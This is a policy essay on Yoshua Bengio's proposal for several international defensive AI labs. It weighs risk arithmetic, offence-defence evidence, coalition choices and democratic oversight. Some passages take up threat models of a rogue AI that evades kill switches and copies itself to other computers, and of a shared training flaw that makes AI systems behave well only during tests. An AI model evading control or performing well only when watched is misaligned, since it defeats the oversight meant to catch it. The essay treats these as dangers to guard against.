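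Estimates of how much enforcement would help don't settle this either. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies carry on with little safety effort, and about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He has since said the reduction would be significantly smaller. Part of the benefit in his estimate comes from giving researchers more time to apply their safety work, so the estimate supports research as well as enforcement.

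The labs could also divert the attention of heads of government from other efforts, such as treaty negotiations. That attention is harder to replace than money, which could come from research budgets that would never have paid for negotiations. If a summit can produce only one serious agreement, a binding limit on the most dangerous systems is probably worth more than a new laboratory. A laboratory might even make things worse by letting leaders claim that they have dealt with the problem. Founders can guard against that by tying the launch to a regulatory commitment, or by asking the labs to deliver the tests that inspectors need.

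A frontier lab that needs five years to catch up would be little use against a catastrophe two years away. A treaty might take just as long, but a small countermeasures lab could start protecting hospital software with existing models within months. Its work would be useful even without a treaty, so countermeasures are the safest choice for founders who don't know whether there will be one. They could add safety research where regulators lack a test, and put off frontier training until they have evidence that defenders need it.

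## One laboratory or several

Bengio would spread the work of building powerful defensive AI over several labs. The main alternative is a single, closely guarded site with no competitors. The number of labs matters because any of them might lose control of the AI it builds. It matters much less for early work such as using somebody else's model to search hospital software for flaws. A small lab doing that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so founders who start there can decide how many labs to open based mostly on cost.

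### Bengio's case for several labs

Bengio wants several labs for three reasons. Having several labs would spread power, they would discover more by trying different approaches, and if one produced a rogue AI, the others would have equally strong systems to counter it.

Bengio expresses the worry about power most clearly in the December statement, where he considers what could go wrong with a single closed AI system that is well ahead of all others. An authoritarian government could take it over, somebody could leak it by mistake, or its operators could lose control of it, and in each case everyone else might be defenceless. In *For true AI governance*, a newspaper article about the turmoil at OpenAI in late 2023, he says he doesn't think nonprofit status is enough protection, because investors had turned out to have a great deal of influence over OpenAI despite its nonprofit structure.

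Bengio points out that the advances that made deep learning, his own field, possible came mainly from a few labs. He thinks academic research works well because groups compete a little while building on each other's results. In his August statement, he added that a network could hire AI specialists outside the United States. The history of deep learning suggests that a handful of labs can be enough. It is weaker evidence that five secretive labs would do better than one large one, because the deep learning labs published their work and anybody could build on it.

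The argument from equal strength makes the strongest assumptions. It requires that the labs share their progress and that they not all answer to one strong authority, which Bengio thinks would itself be a single point of failure. Five branches of one organization, each running a copy of the same AI system, would therefore give little protection, even if they were far apart.

### The case for one site

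In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (October 2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis argued for a single site. Member states would ban everyone outside MAGIC from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, which member states would lower as training became more efficient. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, because they already track their customers' computing use.

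The ban would let MAGIC take its time. Its researchers would start with systems about as capable as existing ones, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and redesign them until they could prove the systems safe. They would build something more capable only after that, and if they couldn't find a proof, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Developers with competitors can't easily do this. Customers prefer systems with more compute and an internet connection, so a cautious developer loses business to less careful ones.

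Hausenloy and colleagues also want constant oversight during training, because they think a system may improve so quickly that an inspection afterwards would come too late. Their facility's computers would be cut off from the internet, and its scientists would undergo strict background checks and work in separate groups. They suggest locating it in a neutral country such as Singapore.

The MAGIC proposal calls for a single international laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development elsewhere, but it does not address whether states would agree to the ban. Without the ban, MAGIC would have to hurry like any other developer. The proposal also concedes that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and it allows for fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, citing Bengio. MAGIC therefore depends much more on the ban than on having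 a single laboratory, and founders could in principle combine the ban with Bengio's network.

A less drastic version of the argument concerns only Western developers. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered it in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively concluded that merging the developers would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A single project would have no Western rivals to race against, more money for security, and fewer security systems that could fail. But each of these advantages is smaller than it looks, because teams within the project might race each other, regulation could slow down separate companies too, and a more valuable target would attract more determined thieves. A single project would also lose the scrutiny of rival developers, who have the expertise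 to find faults in each other's systems and a reason to expose them.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is closer to MAGIC. It compares a project run by several democracies with a US government project, regulated companies and a UN project, and tentatively prefers the first. It argues that the democracies' project should have a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, because being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. The design includes some of the network's protections. The member countries would share out the data centres, the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch, and the model weights would stay encrypted unless two thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them.

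These measures protect well against one country seizing the project but are less useful against the AI system itself. If it evades the kill switches and copies itself elsewhere, no second system of equal strength is available to counter it. Bengio's network is meant for this situation.

### Five labs with a 5% risk each

A network has more chances to stop an accident but also more labs that can cause one. To use invented numbers, suppose that each lab has a 5% chance of losing control of an AI system at some point during its existence, and that if there is only one lab, losing control is a catastrophe because nobody else has an AI capable of stopping it. The single lab then has a 5% risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured the real figures.

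With five labs that fail independently of one another:

- Chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.226, or about 23%
- Chance that all five fail = 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or about one in three million

The network is more than four times as likely as the single lab to have an accident, but it will almost certainly have a healthy lab left to respond.

Labs that share methods don't fail independently, however. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a flaw they all have, such as a training method that goes wrong in the same way everywhere. Let *s* = 0.02 be the chance that this flaw makes all five fail, and *u* the chance that a lab fails for its own reasons if the shared flaw does no harm. Each lab's total risk is still 5%, so:

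- *s* + (1 − *s*) × *u* = 0.05, which gives *u* ≈ 0.031
- Chance that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *u*)⁵ ≈ 0.161, or about 16%
- Chance that all five fail = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*⁵ ≈ 0.020, or about 2%

That leaves a chance of about 14% that some labs fail and others survive. Let *c* be the containment rate, meaning the share of these partial failures in which the surviving labs prevent a catastrophe. The network's risk of catastrophe is then:

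- 0.020 + 0.141 × (1 − *c*)

The network's risk is below the single lab's 5% only if the surviving labs contain more than about 79% of partial failures (*c* > 1 − 0.030 / 0.141). If they contain 90%, the network's risk is about 3.4%. If they contain half, it is about 9%, and a single lab would be safer.

The 79% figure hardly depends on how much of the risk the labs share. It would be 78% without any shared flaw, because a flaw that every lab has would be just as dangerous to a single lab. The shared flaw does limit how much the network can achieve. Even if the surviving labs contained every partial failure, there would still be a 2% chance that all the labs fail together.

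The number of labs matters more. As a rough rule, a network of *n* labs has to contain more than 1 − 1/*n* of its partial failures to be safer than one lab. With the same assumptions as before, including the shared flaw:

| Number of labs | At least one fails | All fail | Containment rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 2% | 66% |
| 5 | 16% | 2% | 79% |
| 10 | 28% | 2% | 89% |

Adding labs may also make containment easier, because more defenders survive an accident. But containment has to improve considerably just to keep the total risk the same. If three labs contain 90% of partial failures, five would have to contain about 94%.

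The example favors the network by assuming that a single lab would be no safer than each of the five. MAGIC's supporters expect its monopoly to allow more time for safety work. If the extra time reduced the single lab's risk to 3%, the network would need to contain about 93% of partial failures. If it reduced the risk below 2%, even containing all of them would not be enough.

The value of extra labs also depends on who else has powerful AI. MAGIC's ban would leave no comparable system outside the facility, which fits the assumption that a single lab's failure is a catastrophe. AI companies with systems as capable as the lab's might help stop the rogue AI. If they stopped half of the failures that leave no healthy lab, the single lab's risk would fall to 2.5%, and five labs would have to contain about 89% of partial failures to do better. Extra labs therefore help most when the network is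 well ahead of everyone else.

All of this concerns accidents in the labs themselves (*q* in the earlier comparison of the risks the labs remove and add). A network might also be better than one lab at stopping a rogue AI built by someone else, and founders would have to count that in its favour.

### Could the surviving labs contain a rogue AI?

The containment rate depends on whether attack is easier than defence, how much warning the defenders get, and whether they have permission to act. Defenders must succeed on all three counts, so the probabilities multiply. If they notice the danger in time in 90% of cases, get permission in 90% of those, and then win 90% of the time, they contain only 73% of partial failures, a rate at which five labs would be more dangerous than one.

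Researchers call the first of these conditions the *offence-defence balance*. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as how much each side has to invest to win. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) sets out good arguments for either side having the advantage in cybersecurity. An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and repair them all. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender can detect it at any of them. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and repaired 61%. An attacker could still have used the flaws it left unrepaired.

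The experiment closest to Bengio's scenario set AI attackers against AI defenders of equal ability. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams, each with one AI agent to protect its own computer and another to break into the opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The defenders repaired at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, while the attackers broke in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers also required the computer's services to have kept running, and to 15.2% when they further required that no attacker had got in. Neither stricter rate differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

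These percentages aren't containment rates, since breaking into a practice computer is far less serious than causing a catastrophe. Many attackers also failed even though the defender had made no successful repair. The sample was small, the model is no longer among the strongest, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software they tested. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a defender will usually beat an equally able attacker, especially if the defender also has to keep a hospital or a power grid running.

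Defenders may do better if they get a strong model first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which couldn't get the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Mosk takes this as a sign that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did.

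However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share may have fallen mostly because the firms disclosed many more flaws, so the study is better evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers than that attacks became rarer. It also can't show whether users installed the repairs. And the firms had a head start over attackers, who had to use weaker models. Labs responding to a rogue AI that came from within the network would not have that advantage, because the AI would be about as capable as their own systems.

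In biology the attacker seems to be ahead. Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organization RAND concluded in a 2025 study, summarized in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, that biotechnology currently favours offence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the AI models that could help somebody design a dangerous sequence also speed up work on vaccines, diagnostics and disease monitoring. But a vaccine design protects nobody until factories have made the doses and clinics have given them, and a surviving lab's AI can do little about that delay once a disease is spreading.

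Prevention is therefore more promising against biological threats than a contest between AI systems. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND plan with nine measures, including restricting dangerous information and the materials for making a weapon. The plan's lead author thinks AI hasn't yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, so there may still be time to put the measures in place. A network could help by testing them, but it would have to start before anything went wrong.

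### Warning and permission

Warning time in cybersecurity is getting shorter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, defenders now sometimes have only days to repair a flaw after its disclosure. Organizations that neglect their defences are even worse off. Earlier theoretical work examined what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that those results matter in practice only if companies do invest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "flash attacks", in which AI breaks into a system within minutes, before any human can react. Repairs are much slower. Mosk cites research in which half of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of detection stayed open for more than nine days.

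A rogue AI from one of the network's own labs could be easier to detect than one from outside, because the other labs would know how it works and where it was running. But the lab that lost control might hesitate to admit it, particularly if it hoped to fix the problem quietly. The founders could require every lab to routinely send its security logs to at least two others, so that they could raise the alarm even if the lab didn't.

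Getting permission to act is a problem because computer viruses cross borders and the labs have no enforcement powers. Bengio expects that several governments would have to cooperate to put defences in place. If a lab in Canada discovered that a rogue AI had copied itself onto computers in Brazil, it could warn the Brazilian authorities, but it might have no right to enter those computers and delete the copies. A request through diplomatic channels could take weeks.

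Governments could agree in advance on what the labs may do without asking permission. Warning the owners of infected computers, publishing software fixes and disconnecting the labs' own machines seem fairly uncontroversial, but entering other people's computers is more contentious. A defensive AI with standing permission to do so would be very dangerous if it went rogue. The agreement should specify which officials decide such cases, and how quickly. The members could also adopt the one-way off-switch that Bengio wanted regulators to have for the most powerful systems, though it would only help if used before the AI had copied itself elsewhere.

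Even authorized defences can be slow to reach the people who need them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools. Attackers can use whatever works, but a hospital or power company needs to know that a tool is reliable before installing it.

### Shared progress and shared flaws

Bengio wants the labs to share their progress so that they stay equally strong. This matters because a lab that is only somewhat behind could find most of its defences too weak when it needs them. In July 2026 the British and US government testing bodies compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with leading American models in a simulated cyberattack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). But Kimi K3 completed the attack only once in ten attempts, while the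 strongest American models did so six or seven times.

When labs share their work, they also pass on their mistakes. Suppose one lab discovers a training method that makes its AI much better at finding intruders, but also teaches the AI to behave well only during tests. The other labs adopt the method because it works, and their usual tests don't reveal the problem. The network then has five equally capable systems with the same hidden fault, and none of them can be trusted to contain the others. Shared security software, training data or test questions could have similar effects.

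In the worked example, labs that share with one another have a 2% chance of a common flaw and contain 90% of partial failures, which gives a 3.4% risk of catastrophe. If they stopped sharing, and this removed the common flaw but each lab still had a 5% risk of failure, they would be safer only if they could still contain at least 85% of partial failures. If that share fell to 60% because some labs had fallen behind, the risk would rise to about 9%. Complete isolation is therefore a poor remedy unless the labs can stay about equally capable without each other's help.

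Bengio's umbrella organization could make the labs more likely to share the same flaws. It would set safety standards for all of them, so if the standards left out an important danger, every lab might overlook it. Common standards are still useful as a minimum, but the labs also need other checks.

### Keeping the labs different

One remedy is for the labs to build their AI in different ways. Hausenloy and colleagues mention systems that imitate human reasoning closely enough for people to predict their limits, and systems that separate knowledge of the world from planning and action. Bengio's example of an AI that can't act on its own is another possibility. A lab that built systems of this kind could use them to check the other labs' defenders. They probably couldn't replace those defenders, because Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the safer designs they describe can't compete with conventional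 systems that have more compute.

Variety costs money because the labs would duplicate some work. They would also face constant pressure to switch to whichever method was ahead. The umbrella organization could counter this by reserving part of its funding for approaches that differ from the leading one, even if those approaches produce somewhat worse results for a while.

The labs could also share some things faster than others. News of an accident or a newly discovered weakness should reach every lab immediately. A new training method could go first to one or two labs, while at least one other keeps a tested older system running until reviewers have examined the new method. The older system would be weaker, but it wouldn't have the new method's flaws. The delay would have to be short, because even a small lag can matter a lot.

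Independent safety reviews can catch shared flaws before they spread. The audits that Bengio suggested in July 2023 may miss problems that the agreed rules don't cover, so reviewers should also design their own tests and keep them secret from the lab under review. The reviewers could come from a lab that doesn't use the same method, or from outside the network. If such reviews halved the risk from the shared flaw in the worked example, from 2% to 1%, the total risk for five labs with a 90% containment rate would fall from about 3.4% to about 2.4%.

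Founders can test whether the labs are different enough. Specialists could attack each lab's defensive AI in a closed computer network and record which attacks succeed. If an attack that defeats one system usually defeats the others, the labs are too similar. In a second exercise, one lab's AI could play a rogue AI while the others try to contain it, with officials from the member countries giving or refusing permission as they would in an emergency. The results would probably be too optimistic, because people will only run such exercises with systems they believe they can control. Even so, if the network contains the practice opponent less than 80% of the time, it has no good reason to open a fifth lab.

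I think three labs would be a sensible start. Bengio's argument depends on having at least three, and in the example a three-lab network requires the lowest containment rate of the networks compared. If the exercises go badly, the founders can hold back the more powerful systems and limit the labs to software repairs and tests, where an accident would do much less harm.

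## Choosing members and keeping control democratic

Three labs offer little protection if one government can shut them all down or use them for its own purposes. Founders therefore have to decide which countries may join and how to keep any one member, company or director from taking control.

### The case for democracies only

Bengio's first argument for a coalition of democracies is that a government could use AI to watch and control its citizens. He expects authoritarian governments to care more about staying in power than about risks to their people, whereas democracies divide power among people who can check one another.

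His second argument is that democracies make better decisions. In the September essay, Bengio compares dictators to machine-learning systems trained by maximum likelihood, which use only the interpretation that best fits the data, and democracies to Bayesian systems, which combine all plausible interpretations, weighting each by its probability.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a lab wants to switch on a new defensive AI that has a 60% chance of being safe and a 40% chance of having a hidden fault. A safe system would bring a benefit of 10, and a faulty one would cause damage of 100.

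- Considering only the likelier interpretation: the system is probably safe, so switch it on.
- Weighing both: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34, so leave it off.

With these stakes, the lab should switch the system on only if the chance of a fault is below 10/110, or about 9%.

However, voting doesn't guarantee the more careful decision. On a board of ten, six members might put the chance of a fault at 5% and four at 60%. The six would win a vote to go ahead, even though the average of the ten estimates is 27%, three times the acceptable level. The board would come closer to Bengio's ideal if it collected estimates before voting, or required a large majority to switch on a dangerous system.

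Bengio gives no evidence that democracies make safer technical decisions, and the historical record is mixed. The Soviet authorities knew of a dangerous flaw in the Chernobyl type of reactor but didn't tell the operators, who triggered it in 1986. In the same year, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. The two countries differed most clearly in their responses, as a US commission published the cause of the Challenger disaster within five months, while the Soviet government at first blamed the Chernobyl operators. Democracies may be better at finding and correcting mistakes than at avoiding them, which is less useful if the first mistake is irreversible. Secrecy would weaken this advantage, because journalists and voters couldn't see what had gone wrong in the labs.

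Democracies haven't been especially strict about AI, either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in places that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, Chile and the European Union. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

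The argument about power is stronger, since it doesn't require democracies to be wise. But it only works while the members remain democracies, so the founding treaty needs a suspension rule. The rule could list conditions that members must keep meeting, such as competitive elections and courts that can overrule the government. If a country were accused of violating them, the other members would vote on whether to suspend it. They could stop sending it results immediately, but they couldn't take back what its lab already knew, and the lab's building and computers would still be on its territory. This is a good reason to admit few countries at first.

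### Would rivals see a bid for dominance?

They probably would, at least if the labs built frontier models. A Chinese official would see a group of countries, mostly American allies, developing powerful AI in secret with help from their security agencies. The labs' rules would forbid military and economic dominance, but the official couldn't check whether the labs obeyed them.

In November 2025 Bengio co-signed *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan for countries other than the United States and China to build frontier models together. It promises members stronger military capabilities and a stronger negotiating position. The partnership has a wider mission than the network he proposed in 2023 and doesn't replace it. But if the same governments paid for both, rivals would have good reason to doubt that the network's labs were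 purely defensive.

In an August 2023 statement, Bengio wanted the agreement with China to include a promise not to use powerful AI in military attacks on each other, or to destabilize each other's government or economy. Such a promise could reduce the suspicion. The network could add limits that outsiders can check, for example by letting foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres without seeing its research. Rivals would also have much less to fear if the labs only searched software for flaws and trained no frontier models. But a tool that finds flaws can help an attacker, so the labs would need to show that they report the flaws and don't stockpile them.

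### Secrets among allies, standards with everyone

To deal with rivals, Bengio proposes that allied democracies keep countermeasures among themselves, while a separate, globally representative body sets safety standards for all countries, including China.

Bengio also proposed that the negotiations start with the United States and China, which would agree on principles for managing and monitoring AI risks and on a process for revising them. The talks would then widen to the G7 and other important countries, whether or not they were like-minded, and finally to the rest of the world through the UN, the OECD or similar organizations. Countries without advanced AI would pass safety laws and accept monitoring, and in return would share in the benefits.

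The network needs the second tier because allies alone can't control what other countries release. In April 2026, Bengio estimated that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports Bengio's warning that openly released models could become more dangerous than Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. He therefore wanted China to be part of any agreement.

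Washington and Beijing took a first step in May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). In September they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a round of talks for November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). On 10 November he said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

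In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents will be of little use until both governments know what is happening inside their own companies. Each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The network would want the same warnings, so its umbrella organization should ask to be connected to the channel.

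Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump opposed any global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China also wants the UN to have a central role.

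The US government has therefore begun the first stage of Bengio's plan but rejected the last. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Delaying the labs until a global standards body exists would be a mistake. They could publish their own safety standards and invite other countries, including China, to criticize and adopt them.

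It won't always be clear which tier something belongs to. A test that shows whether a model can break into hospital computer systems is useful to every regulator, but the most detailed version would also help an attacker. The umbrella organization could publish what the test measures and what result is acceptable, and keep the working attacks within the network.

### Four possible coalitions

In his August 2023 statement, Bengio suggested the Five Eyes as possible members of the network. The G7 is a somewhat larger group of rich democracies. Both groups include the United States, which has most of the chips. Abecassis and colleagues cite estimates that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. The United States therefore had about 93% of the G7's total.

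Bengio wanted the remaining members to have comparable AI power if one democracy fell. If that country were the United States, the other G7 countries would have about 7% of the chips, which is a serious problem for his design. The Five Eyes would do no better, since Britain and Canada have only part of that 7%. A network built on either group would need large computing centres outside the United States before it could protect anyone against the fall of American democracy.

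Allies also have recent reasons to worry about depending on Washington. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled the models for every customer. A lab in Canada or Britain that relied on them for its defences would have lost access just as quickly.

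*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of governments and companies, with members such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, perhaps an advance commitment to buy the next generation of chips. The practical argument for American leadership is that the United States has the companies, energy and security. But the other members would depend on one country, a dependence that Bengio's network is meant to avoid.

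Middle powers are the main alternative. The term has no settled definition, but writers on AI mostly use it for advanced economies other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues argue that such countries could build competitive models by pooling their resources. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than those two. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure includes people such as French researchers at Californian companies, who may not want to move home, and because being widely cited isn't the same as being good at training frontier models.

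The computing gap is harder to close. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost more than $20 billion. They expected Europe to have five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. By April 2026, only four were expected by 2028, according to Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 66* (2026). The centres would also run on American chips. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a US rule of November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced chips to countries such as Singapore and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule targets Chinese companies that use data centres abroad, but it shows that Washington can restrict third countries too.

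Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, think the middle powers can't realistically catch up. According to Aventine's summary, they would have these countries align with one superpower and control something it needs, as the Netherlands does with the machines for making advanced chips. Leicht also expects countries that pay for a joint model to quarrel over who controls it. Bengio accepts that this will be difficult but thinks countries should try anyway, partly to practice governing powerful AI together.

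The objection about catching up applies to labs building frontier models. It is much weaker for a lab that uses existing models to find software flaws, because that lab doesn't need to match OpenAI's spending. The dispute over control could arise in any coalition, but it may be easier to settle while the labs have little of value to control.

A coalition that includes both the United States and China would have nearly 90% of the world's AI computing power and the best claim to speak for everyone. But the two countries don't trust each other enough to share secret defences. TAG24 reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of stealing US technology on an "industrial scale", and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes continuing disputes over chips and export controls. China's membership therefore makes more sense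 in the body that sets standards.

| Coalition | Talent | Chips | Trust | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Very strong, mostly in the US | Very many, nearly all American | Long practice in sharing secrets, but reliant on Washington | Low: five rich countries |
| G7 | Very strong | Very many, about 93% American | Allies with less practice in sharing secrets as a group | Somewhat broader, still only rich countries |
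| Middle powers | Strong, but many researchers work in the US | Few, and American-made | No dominant member, but little experience together | Potentially broad |
| With the US and China | Strongest | Close to nine tenths of the world total | Too little for secret work | Highest |

A few middle-power democracies would be the best founders for a network that starts with countermeasures. They could invite the United States as a research partner, since the network needs contact with American companies and security agencies. Abecassis and colleagues suggest similar levels of participation for their own partnership. The founders should ensure that the labs can keep working if any one country leaves, and can test this by having the labs run for a month without that country's money, models and computers. If the labs later need to train frontier models, the founders will have to negotiate with Washington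 for chips and should insist on installing them in several countries.

### What OpenAI's board crisis showed

Choosing trustworthy countries doesn't settle who controls the labs. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the board was replaced.

In his Financial Times article about the crisis, Bengio pointed to the investors' influence. But he didn't want governments to take over AI labs either, since they might use the labs for warfare or authoritarian goals. He called instead for oversight by a national regulator together with civil society, independent academics and the international community.

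Other writers explained the board's defeat differently. Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again* treats it as part of a historical pattern in which capital usually wins disputes over the future of an innovative product. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* argues that the board lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, criticizes the charter, which committed OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first. The magazine also doubts that any six people could have done the job the founders gave the board.

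Bengio's labs would have no investors, but a government that pays most of the bills, or a company that supplies the computers, could have the same influence as an investor. The network's board also needs authority that people will obey in a crisis. The board could test this once a year by ordering a lab, without warning, to pause a project and timing how long it takes to comply.

### Public money without government control

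A publicly funded lab can be independent if governments jointly set its mission and budget years in advance and leave research and hiring to the lab. In its discussion of OpenAI, Warwick Business School recommends a suitable legal form, the company limited by guarantee. Such a company has no shareholders, so an outsider can gain control of it only through its members. The school suggests admitting only people with experience in governance or community work. The lab still won't be independent if a ministry chooses all the members.

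How the members divide the cost matters as much as the total. Suppose a lab spends €100 million a year and has €100 million in reserve. If one country pays 60% of the cost and leaves, the reserve can cover the missing money for 20 months. If five countries pay 20% each and one leaves, the reserve can cover it for five years, which gives the lab time to find another member. Contributions of equipment should count too, because a country that pays little but hosts all the computers can still stop the work.

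The board should include civil society groups, independent academics and people from several countries, with no group holding a majority. Governments shouldn't pick the civil society members, who could come from a panel that civil society organizations elect. The board also needs its own technical staff so that it doesn't depend on the director for explanations of the director's own work.

A large board may be slow, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that long searches for consensus have hampered earlier international projects. They want member states to oversee leaders who are free to run operations. The network could let a lab's director make everyday decisions and reserve a few for the board, such as whether to train or release a more capable model. Starting a dangerous project could require four fifths of the votes, while any three members could pause it until the next meeting. This would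 give the worried minority in the earlier example more weight than a simple majority vote would. The board would need a separate procedure for emergencies, when pausing a defensive AI might be more dangerous than letting it run.

Outside auditors would check that the lab follows its rules. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, Bengio recommended auditors or insurers for AI companies because regulators lack the expertise to judge the most advanced models. Insurers have their own money at stake, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so the network would have to rely mainly on auditors. The umbrella organization should choose and pay them, since a lab that hires its own auditors can replace the strict ones. Auditors also need the power to act on their findings. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the AI evaluation bodies in their sample had it. The network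 could require a lab to fix a serious problem by a set date or stop the work concerned.

The founders should decide in advance what would show that a safeguard has failed:

| Safeguard | Failure it guards against | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Charter with a single mission | The lab drifts into military or commercial work | An army or company receives tools unrelated to defence against rogue AI |
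| Funding agreed by several states | One state directs the research | The lab changes a project after one member threatens to withhold money |
| Mixed board | The director or one group takes over | The board never rejects a plan, or hears of major decisions afterwards |
| Outside audit | The lab hides accidents or breaks its rules | Auditors report the same serious problem twice |
| Oversight by legislators | Secrecy hides abuses from voters | Legislators learn of a serious incident from the press |

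### Can democracies govern secret work?

Voters can't judge research they aren't allowed to see, and publishing it might help attackers. Democracies have the same problem with their secret services, and many let a small committee of legislators see classified material and question officials on the public's behalf. The network could have a similar committee, but the record of existing ones shows that access to secrets isn't enough for effective oversight.

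In March 2013 Ron Wyden, a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents to journalists.

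The British committee finished a report on Russian interference in 2019 but needed the prime minister's clearance to publish it. He cleared it only after that year's election, and the report came out in July 2020.

A committee for the network should be able to publish a short warning without permission from the labs or governments, once it has removed technical details that would help an attacker. It should also control its own timetable. The mission, budget, membership, voting rules and number of serious accidents can be public from the start, since an attacker can't learn from them how a defence works.

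Oversight is also harder across borders, because intelligence services usually promise not to share a foreign partner's secrets without permission, which can keep those secrets from their own legislature's committee. If Canadian legislators could see only the Canadian lab and German legislators only the German one, no elected official would see the whole network. A joint committee with members from every participating legislature could see all of it, if the founding treaty gave the committee access to every lab. Its members would still need expert help and could become too friendly with the people they oversee. This kind of oversight is weaker than public debate, so the labs should keep secret only what they need to.

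### A voice for the Global South

Countries outside the coalition would bear much of the risk without having agreed to it, and the network would need their help to remove a rogue AI from their computers. Bengio wanted a link between the umbrella organization and the UN to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries at the Global South's expense. He didn't say which decisions the link would let poorer countries make.

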